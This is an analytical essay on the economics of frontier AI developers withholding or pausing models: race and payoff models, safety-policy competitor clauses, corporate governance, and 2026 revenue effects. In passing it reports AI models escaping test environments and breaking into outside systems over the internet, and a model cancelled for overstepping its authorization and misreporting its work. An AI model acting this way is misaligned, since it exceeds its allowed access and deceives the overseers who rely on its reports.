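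Anthropic has a legal duty to weigh more than profit, but that duty alone doesn't show whether a decision to hold a model back was financial. According to Anthropic's registration statement, a trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors, which gives some protection against purely financial decisions. Outsiders would still need to know what the directors saw and how they voted.

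Some facts that outsiders can observe would help:

| Observable fact | Points towards safety | Points towards commerce |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The developer published a threshold before testing | It gave a reason only afterwards |
| Timing of release | Release follows a successful test of safeguards | Release follows new capacity or a rival's launch |
| Access | The developer vets customers by intended use, including some who pay little | It favours high payers and excludes competitors |
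| Internal use | Staff also face limits, if the danger lies in theft or the model's own behaviour | Staff use the model freely |
| Spare capacity | The developer holds back even with idle machines | It releases the model once machines are free |

No single row is decisive. For example, heavy internal use of Model 2 would be odd if Anthropic feared that the model might act against the wishes of Anthropic's staff, but it would make sense if the company feared misuse by outsiders. A published threshold is better evidence because a developer cannot easily choose one to suit its sales position months after publication, though it can still change the threshold.

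*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, proposes similar tests for a genuine pause. The developer must stop before release, or before a set threshold, and must follow a rule it accepted in advance. The essay contrasts such a pause with the American government's order on 12 June to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers lost access just as they would have in a voluntary pause, but the order came after release and did not follow a rule Anthropic had agreed to.

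### Do leaders support limits to protect themselves?

Critics go further and accuse leading developers of favouring limits on AI to protect their position. Stratechery makes a strong version of this argument about Anthropic. It says the company believes that only Anthropic should build the most advanced models. It also says Anthropic's safety policies repeatedly turn out to be good for business, because they help the company gather data, move closer to its customers and keep competitors from using its best models.

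A leading company could also gain an advantage by asking others to slow down while using its own withheld models. The analyst ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach artificial general intelligence first if its rivals slowed down and it did not pause internally. A limit on public releases alone would not remove this advantage.

Stratechery replies to the cynics that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say about danger, and that their sincerity helps the company recruit researchers who want to build powerful AI and also worry about it. This answers the accusation of bad faith but not the worry about who benefits, because sincere people can still favour rules that happen to suit them.

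Many limits on frontier models would hurt the leading company. If every company faced the same capability ceiling, rivals could catch up and the leader could no longer charge extra for being ahead. A leader interested only in protecting its position would prefer a ban on new entrants, or rules with high fixed costs, such as testing that small competitors could not afford. It would also want its internal models exempted. Outsiders can check a proposal for these features without knowing its supporters' motives.

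## Why is it costly for one company to hold back alone?

A developer whose staff think a model is too risky to release yet still has to guess what its rivals will do. If it waits and they don't, it loses customers, and the public may be no safer. So two companies can both release early even though each would prefer that both waited.

In the table below, companies A and B each have a new model that their staff consider somewhat risky. The numbers are profits in arbitrary units.

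| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A releases | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to release a frontier model or hold it back. If B holds back, A earns 10 by releasing and 8 by holding back. If B releases, A earns 5 by releasing and 3 by holding back. A earns more by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both release and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from A to hold back would not solve it, because B would earn more by releasing whether or not it believed A.

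Liability or lost trust can change the game. Say a company that releases alone has a 20% chance of an accident, after which lawsuits and departing customers leave it with a loss of 5 instead of a profit of 10. Its expected profit falls to 7. Now A does better to hold back if B holds back (8 against 7), but still does better to release if B releases (5 against 3). Mutual restraint and mutual release are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A should hold back when

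$$8p + 3(1-p) > 7p + 5(1-p)$$

which means *p* must be above two-thirds. A heavier penalty makes trust easier. If the lone releaser could expect only 4, A would need to be just over one-third sure of B.

Developers also face this choice repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did before. Even with the original numbers, both can keep holding back if each threatens to release every month after the other first does. A company that breaks the arrangement earns 10 a month instead of 8 until its rival notices, and 5 a month from then on. If it values each month's profit at 90% of the previous month's, breaking the arrangement pays only if the rival takes nine months or more to notice. Rivals see a public release the same day, but they might not find out for months that a company has kept training models or using them internally.

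### Racing to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

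A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

The trade-off is easiest to see when no team knows how skilled anybody is, including itself. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

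$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this exceeds 1, the team takes every precaution. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a case where skill ranges from 0 to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows anyone's skill | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
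| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, risk rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that it also rises as teams learn more about everyone's skill. When everyone's skill is public, the best team knows how cautious it can be and still win. It sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2 and it has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

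These patterns have exceptions. Adding teams lowers the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than caution. In that case, only unskilled teams skimp on caution, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

A company's enmity toward a rival is roughly what it loses if that rival wins. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it loses less from Anthropic's success than OpenAI does. Shareholdings like this might make a race slightly safer by reducing enmity.

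### Races that last for years

The teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, but real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. Two economic models from autumn 2026 allow for some of this.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. He adds up the danger over the whole race and calculates how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it:

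$$\text{hurdle} = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 7.5% and a *π* of one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three laboratories, the hurdle would be the discount rate, 0.25%. A month of delay therefore has to remove about 33 times as much danger to be acceptable to a racing laboratory as it would under a shared rule.

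The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. This raises the hurdle from 0.25% to 0.75%. The other 7.5 percentage points come from the chance to take the prize from a rival. The industry as a whole gains nothing when that happens, because one of the laboratories wins the prize at any speed.

In Gan's main example, racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under a common rule they take 69 months with a 6% chance. These are not forecasts, so the direction of the results is more useful than their size. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set *κ* so that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing on research.

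In this model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. If the prize is small compared with what each laboratory keeps by surviving, rivals might speed up slightly in response to a small slowdown. Each laboratory also races harder when it has more rivals. In one set of calculations, each laboratory devotes 11% of its computing to research when there are two laboratories, 50% when there are three and 95% when there are four.

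Gan also finds that if each laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Distillation has a similar but weaker effect because copying takes months.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising companies that can each change how fast they advance at any moment. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced company is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research improves. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

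The companies race if the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. In between, either outcome can be stable. This shift from racing to restraint resembles the one in the payoff table when the lone releaser's profit falls from 10 to 7. Faster safety progress and a lower discount rate also favour restraint. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies cannot see what their rivals are doing, because a company that hides new abilities until it releases them can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

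The finding that information makes a race more dangerous applies to teams that choose only once, which can use information about rivals only to judge how cautious they can be. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to respond to a rival's move, which explains why the results seem to conflict. Developers release several models a year, so their situation is probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, at least until one gets so far ahead that the others can no longer respond.

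### Safer technology, bolder use

Making a technology safer does not always make a race to deploy it safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. In the model, efforts to make the riskiest technology safer can partly or wholly backfire when neither state is using it, an effect economists call risk compensation.

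A developer might have a modest model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a powerful one with a 20% chance. It considers 20% too dangerous and releases the modest model. Its engineers then halve the powerful model's risk to 10%, and the developer decides the extra sales justify the risk and releases that model. The powerful model has become safer, but the chance of a disaster has risen from 2% to 10%. The engineers' work would reduce the overall danger only if it brought the powerful model's risk below 2%.

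In Gan's model, laboratories respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels only part of the safety gain. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but with faster racing it falls only to 66%. Across several such improvements, faster racing cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain.

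Stafford and his co-authors also conclude that a state far behind its rival waits, because cutting corners would not help it enough, while a state close behind a bitter rival takes the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is partly consistent with this. It reports that human players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that players also reacted to what their opponent had just done. The players did not have to answer to a board, a regulator or a customer, so the experiment is better evidence of the temptation to cut corners than of how companies respond to it.

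### Sellers with customers to lose

Several assumptions in these models fit a state or a secret laboratory better than a company that sells to the public.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with a single winner, but AI developers compete again every few months, and several can sell models at once. A company that releases a model three months late loses some sales but can catch up with its next one. Waiting therefore does less harm to a company than it would in a single race, unless a leading company can use its best model to speed up its own research and extend its lead.

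In most race models, a disaster also hurts everybody, whoever caused it, but an ordinary commercial accident hurts the seller most. If a model deletes a customer's files, its developer may lose that customer to a more careful rival. In the payoff table, the careful company might get 8 instead of 3 after the other company's accident. With a 20% chance of an accident, its expected payoff from holding back alone would be 4. A company would then need to be only half sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, rather than two-thirds sure.

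In Armstrong's model, teams lose speed whenever they add safety, and nobody pays them for it. Real business customers may pay for reliability, so some safety work makes a product more attractive. A company can also withdraw a faulty model, whereas Armstrong's game ends when the first team finishes.

Customers can punish a company for only some accidents, however. They have to know about the harm, trace it to the model and care about it. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack might not be a customer of the company whose model the attackers used, so it has no business to take elsewhere, and it might never learn which model they used. A customer might even prefer a model with fewer safeguards if other people bear the risk. And after a catastrophe on the scale that Gan or Fudenberg and Koh have in mind, the company would have worse problems than losing customers. Customer pressure is therefore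 strongest against everyday failures, while developers mostly hold models back because of rare, severe ones.

### Competitor clauses in safety policies

Developers also account for their rivals' behaviour in their own safety policies. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI writes that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for a type of dangerous ability if another developer released a system with that ability and weaker safeguards.

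To use the clause, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released or developed such a system. It must then judge that a change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the new version, uses the shorter phrase "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line.

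OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. A criminal who can already get instructions for a weapon from one model gains little from a second. But if two models might each escape their developers' control, the second adds a new danger. Two independent 2% risks make a combined risk of almost 4%. OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk should rule out weaker safeguards in that case, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

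OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, which limits how far it can lower its own safeguards in response. But even a careless company with few customers can lower OpenAI's minimum by releasing a model.

Anthropic made a bigger change. In the 2023 first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched levels of ability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The pledge to pause did not depend on what other companies did.

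The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide recommendations. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

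Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. They also apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
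| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To delay until it can match or exceed their overall reduction of risk |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is an inference from what the other two rows leave out. In the payoff table's terms, Anthropic promises to hold back if everyone else does, or if it is so far ahead that it would lose little by waiting. It makes no promise for the case where it would lose the most by waiting. Several developers had models of similar quality in 2026, so Anthropic may well face the situation in the last row.

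Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead also weakens over time, because delaying shrinks the lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and considered three months a significant lead, it could delay for about three months before the promise no longer applied. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still listed an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Dropping the old pledge is easy to defend if Anthropic's rivals would have ignored a pause. In the payoff table, a company that holds back while its rival releases gets 3 instead of 5, and the rival gets 10 instead of 5. Gan's results also suggest that the public would gain relatively little.

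An unconditional pledge could still have had some value if the game was closer to the second version, where a company is penalized for releasing alone. A rival that needs to be two-thirds sure that Anthropic will hold back would have found a public pledge reassuring. A conditional promise gives it less to rely on, because each company may be waiting for evidence that the other is careful. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem by publishing regular reports on its models' risks and seeking outside reviewers for them, but a rival still has to decide whether the reports are convincing.

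### Who can refuse to race?

Anthropic has unusually strong defences against shareholders who want faster releases. It is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors. The trust's special shares pay no dividends and give it no stake in the company's value.

Anthropic has also created a single Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders formed, that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. If the founders agree, public shareholders cannot outvote them, even on the directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic's main business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. An investment fund could not force a release even if it bought billions of dollars of stock.

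The founders can also use the same power to oppose caution. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over only after enough of them have left. He also doubts that the trust is mainly an AI safety body. If he is right, the decision to hold back a profitable model rests largely with the seven founders.

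Under Anthropic's February policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being risky too. This is a useful check because competition is a tempting excuse, but management decides how to present the argument.

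OpenAI's structure resembles Anthropic's in some ways. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its commercial arm also became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint its directors. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also received about a quarter of the company's shares, so it has more money for charitable work when OpenAI's value rises. The foundation could still put safety first, but a long delay would reduce what it could give away.

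All these arrangements allow someone to forgo profit, but they do not reduce the cost of doing so. If a delay costs $4 billion, directors of a public benefit corporation can approve it without neglecting their duty to shareholders, but the company still loses $4 billion. Directors of an ordinary company could often defend the same delay by arguing that an accident would cost shareholders more. The public benefit form matters most when directors expect a delay to lose money even in the long run, but they then have the least financial reason to approve it.

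Public shareholders without voting control can still influence a company by selling their shares, because a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money. If Anthropic were worth $1.2 trillion and sold $50 billion of new shares, the buyers would own 4% of the company. If delaying a model had first cut its value by 30%, the same $50 billion would buy 5.6%. That would cost existing owners, but it would not force a company with more than $100 billion in cash to release the model. A developer that has to raise money every few months would feel more pressure.

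Prospective shareholders may also influence what a company tells the public. thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, to make the company sound as much like a normal business as possible. If so, the company may have attracted shareholders who would be surprised by a long pause.

Lenders receive at most a fixed payment, so they gain nothing from a spectacular success and have more reason than shareholders to dislike a gamble. But they do want steady revenue. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade. If low revenue triggered the higher interest rate in the Broadcom financing agreement, Anthropic could owe up to about $1.7 billion more a year. Broadcom could claim that money even if revenue was low because Anthropic had held back a dangerous model, and neither the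 trust nor the founders could cancel the obligation by vote.

Staff may feel the pressure to release most directly, because many AI companies pay them partly in shares. An engineer with $5 million of stock loses $500,000 if a delay lowers the share price by 10%. If the price stays low, a rival can hire that engineer more easily. The people who test a model and report its dangers may therefore lose money if the company delays the release because of their reports.

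Anthropic has some protection against this. Its policy lets staff report violations anonymously and forbids agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Employees other than the founders also get a special class of votes on limited matters. thezvi reports that these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, so staff who have given up more of their own gains have more say. They may still want a high share price to benefit the charities they support.

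## What happened to the companies that held models back in 2026?

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a strong model from most or all customers and paused some training. Neither came close to running out of money. It is much harder to tell whether holding back reduced their sales, because both were launching other models and cutting prices at the same time.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

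In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations. It cited safety as a reason, and its partners used the model to find and fix security flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Everyone else could still buy Anthropic's Opus models. In June, Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos and put Fable 5, the version with safeguards, on general sale, so most customers waited about two months for a model of that class.

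Those months fell in Anthropic's fastest-growing quarter of the year. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reports that the company's revenue rose 132% in the first quarter and 144% in the second. Anthropic might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale, but it was short of computing capacity and might not have been able to serve the extra demand. Mythos was also new, so nobody had to give up a model they already relied on.

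On 12 June, less than two weeks after Fable 5 launched, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Fable 5's customers had to give up a model they already had. Anthropic could keep selling Opus 4.8, and by autumn it was selling a new version of Fable 5, called Fable 5.1. Its quarterly accounts combine revenue from all its models, so outsiders cannot work out what the suspension cost.

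### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6 Astra

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some training. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks and affected reinforcement learning for models OpenAI was preparing to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

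OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a model in training exploited a configuration error to get onto the internet. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also stopped running those models internally, so its staff could not use them for research.

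During the pause, OpenAI set AI agents to look for ways out of its training systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that was still connected. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without any internet access. That restriction could set OpenAI back more than the pause did, since a model may learn less about using live websites if it cannot practise on them.

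Customers would hardly have noticed the September pause, because OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, both before training resumed. It had released its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI promoted Astra as the world's best model for operating a computer.

OpenAI blocked advanced cyber requests in the public version of Astra and, according to Axios, gave only a small group of testers the full abilities. Sales still surged after the launch, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Most buyers probably wanted Astra for office work or programming and lost little from the block. OpenAI is also preparing models specifically for cybersecurity, so it may still earn money from some of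 the abilities it blocked.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests (Gizchina, *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (quoted in Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The New York Times reported that the model did not meet safety standards (cited in Moon, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, 2026).

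OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it described the new GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent at a fifth of the price. In October it added GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for high-volume work. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the cancelled model. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released the cancelled model.

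The cancellation did not cap capability. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It scored 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Agents' Last Exam test, at less than a third of the cost. But buyers had little reason to choose it over GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, which came within 0.5% of it on a programming test and cost about a fifth as much to use.

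### Anthropic's paused environments and delayed training

Anthropic had its own security failures. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, four of its models got into real computer systems because somebody had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic suspended some of these tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise. It said in August that the pause had lasted several weeks. It kept selling its existing models throughout and released Opus 5.5 in September.

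Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had also delayed a training run by more than a month to guard against theft. The delay affected pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. Anthropic warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

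On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

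He may have been describing the delay described in the prospectus or a second one. Anthropic filed the prospectus in October, before it could have missed a November start, which suggests there were two delays. If so, they total more than ten weeks. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

There is no commercial result yet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the investment firm Wedbush expects no material change in Anthropic's revenue or computing needs in the near term. We would expect this even if the delay later proves expensive, because Anthropic had nothing from this training run to sell in 2026.

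### How reliable are the revenue figures?

None of the revenue figures for 2026 are audited. Anthropic's are the most reliable because the company published them in a filing that makes it legally liable to investors for errors. OpenAI's come mostly from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* relies on one such source and notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites several anonymous sources who said OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion in late September.

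| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in the second quarter | $11.56 billion, up 144% | Company filing, unaudited (Rijo) |
| Anthropic, revenue in the third quarter | $16.96 billion, up 47% | Company filing, unaudited (Rijo) |
| OpenAI, revenue in the third quarter | $10 billion, up nearly 50% | Unnamed source (Bloomberg) |
| OpenAI, run-rate in mid-August | Over $40 billion | Press report (The Business Times) |
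| OpenAI, recurring revenue in late September | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources (Mills) |
| OpenAI, run-rate at the end of September | About $50 billion | Unnamed sources (Hindustan Times) |
| OpenAI, run-rate at the end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed sources (Hindustan Times) |

Some reports give Anthropic's third-quarter growth as 45%, because they used an early revenue estimate of $16.8 billion.

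The two September figures for OpenAI are much further apart, and $50 billion fits the other numbers better. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter is an average annual rate of $40 billion. If sales rose steadily through the quarter to a rate of $50 billion, they started at $30 billion, a little above the second quarter's average of about $27 billion. To end at $70 billion, they would have had to start at $10 billion, far below the second-quarter level, or jump suddenly in the last few weeks. Mills' sources may have used a broader measure, such as one that includes signed contracts OpenAI has not yet billed. The reported rise from $40 billion to nearly $70 billion in about six weeks is therefore weak evidence of how fast OpenAI's sales grew.

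### Did holding back cost OpenAI sales?

OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in a quarter when it paused training twice. This is weak evidence that pausing does no commercial harm, because customers were buying models that OpenAI had already trained, and the September pause began ten days before the quarter ended. Bloomberg credits the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and more useful agents.

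Astra can explain only part of it, because OpenAI's run-rate had reportedly passed $40 billion by mid-August, three weeks before Astra went on sale. In July, OpenAI had cut the price of one of its flagship models to a fifth, which may have mattered more in the first half of the quarter.

OpenAI's run-rate then stalled at about $50 billion through October and November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. The people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal mostly blamed the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also links the two. However, GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last two weeks of that period, so its reception cannot explain the first six or seven weeks of the stall.

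The cancelled model might explain some of the earlier stagnation. OpenAI had planned to offer a better Astra in October, but instead offered GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly equivalent to the existing Astra. Customers who switched from Astra and used the same number of tokens paid a fifth as much. Anthropic had also just released Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available until GPT-6.2 arrived, so customers who wanted the strongest model in October had a good reason to consider Anthropic.

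By a rough estimate, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI at most about $1 billion of revenue in November. If $50 billion is nearly 20% below the outlook, the outlook was about $62 billion, and the gap is worth about $1 billion a month. The cancellation is unlikely to have caused all of it. However, if OpenAI set the outlook after the cancellation, it had already allowed for some of the loss, and this limit would be too low. A billion dollars is a considerable sum, but the company's operating loss was already $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to a report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

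### Why did Anthropic slow down?

The 97-percentage-point fall in Anthropic's growth rate between the second and third quarters overstates the slowdown. The company added about $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, about a fifth less. To match the second quarter's 144% growth rate, it would have needed to add $16.6 billion in the third.

Price cuts explain little of the slowdown, since growth would have been only about five percentage points higher without them. Customers may also use less AI in the summer, but Anthropic grew so quickly in earlier years that a seasonal pattern would hardly show in its past results. A shortage of machines could also have limited sales, although the company rented extra capacity to relieve it.

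Model quality is a more convincing explanation. thezvi reports that people disliked Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, all released before Opus 5.5. OpenAI was offering large discounts at the time, and it began selling Astra in September. Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of the quarter, so it probably hurt Anthropic's third-quarter sales less than OpenAI's July price cuts did.

Anthropic's largest customers do not seem to have left. The Indian Express reports that customers outside the top five brought in about 79% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 64% in the first. Spending by the top five still roughly doubled, from about $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion, while revenue from everyone else more than quadrupled. Some of these customers might have spent more if Anthropic's models had been better, so the figures do not rule out lost sales to OpenAI.

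Anthropic's caution may have contributed in three ways. The Fable suspension took a product off sale in mid-June, and some of its customers may not have come back. Fable's 30-day storage of customer data may have put off some businesses. Pausing the environments may also have delayed Opus 5.5. If Anthropic had released it in August instead of late September, the third quarter would probably have looked better. There is no public evidence that the pause delayed the release, but reinforcement learning comes late in a model's development, so losing several weeks of it could plausibly have done so.

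Caution is still a poor explanation for the whole slowdown, because Anthropic grew by 144% in the second quarter while keeping Mythos from nearly all its customers.

### Costs that arrive later

A developer that withholds a finished model loses sales from the day the model would have launched. If it pauses reinforcement learning, the loss may come weeks or a few months later, when the next model is late. If it delays pre-training, the loss comes even later.

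If Anthropic's new model needs three months of pre-training and three more of further training and tests, a mid-November start would have put it on sale in mid-May 2027. A six-week delay would move that to the end of June. New releases contributed an estimated $3.6 billion after costs in the third quarter, as calculated earlier, and at that rate the delay would lose Anthropic about $1.7 billion. The loss could be much smaller if existing models are still selling well in May, or larger if a rival releases a better model first. The delay will have almost no effect on Anthropic's results for the end of 2026.

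A training pause can increase revenue at first if a developer that is short of computing capacity uses the idle machines to serve customers. The next quarter's accounts alone might therefore make the delay look good for business.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with the financial accounts, because such lost sales would not appear there as a cost.

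### Why a longer halt would be different

The 2026 cases show that a leading developer can survive short, partial limits if it has other products to sell. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and then for 11 days, and its customers waited at most seven extra weeks for a new Astra. Anthropic's training delay is longer but has not yet affected anything it sells. Neither company stopped training and product launches at the same time.

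The companies also chose most of these limits themselves, and they may have been more willing to hold back when they had less to lose. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra just as it was about to launch GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer that had only one strong model, or had just fallen behind its rivals, might have lost far more from the same decision. OpenAI and Anthropic also both restricted some training over the summer, so each gave the other less of a head start than it would have by pausing alone.

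Both also had plenty of money. OpenAI says it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover operating losses at the third-quarter rate for almost three years. But its bills are due to rise, because it has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times. Spread evenly over four years, that is about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its run-rate revenue in November. Two months without growth are a disappointment, but if a long halt kept its revenue at $50 billion for two years, OpenAI would have to renegotiate its contracts or find investors willing to pay for them.

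## What do financial markets reveal about the value of faster progress?

A six-week training delay may take half a year to show up in a developer's accounts, but share prices can react within minutes of the news. Economists measure such reactions with event studies, which compare a share's price movement after unexpected news with the movement expected from the wider market's performance.

### How an event study works

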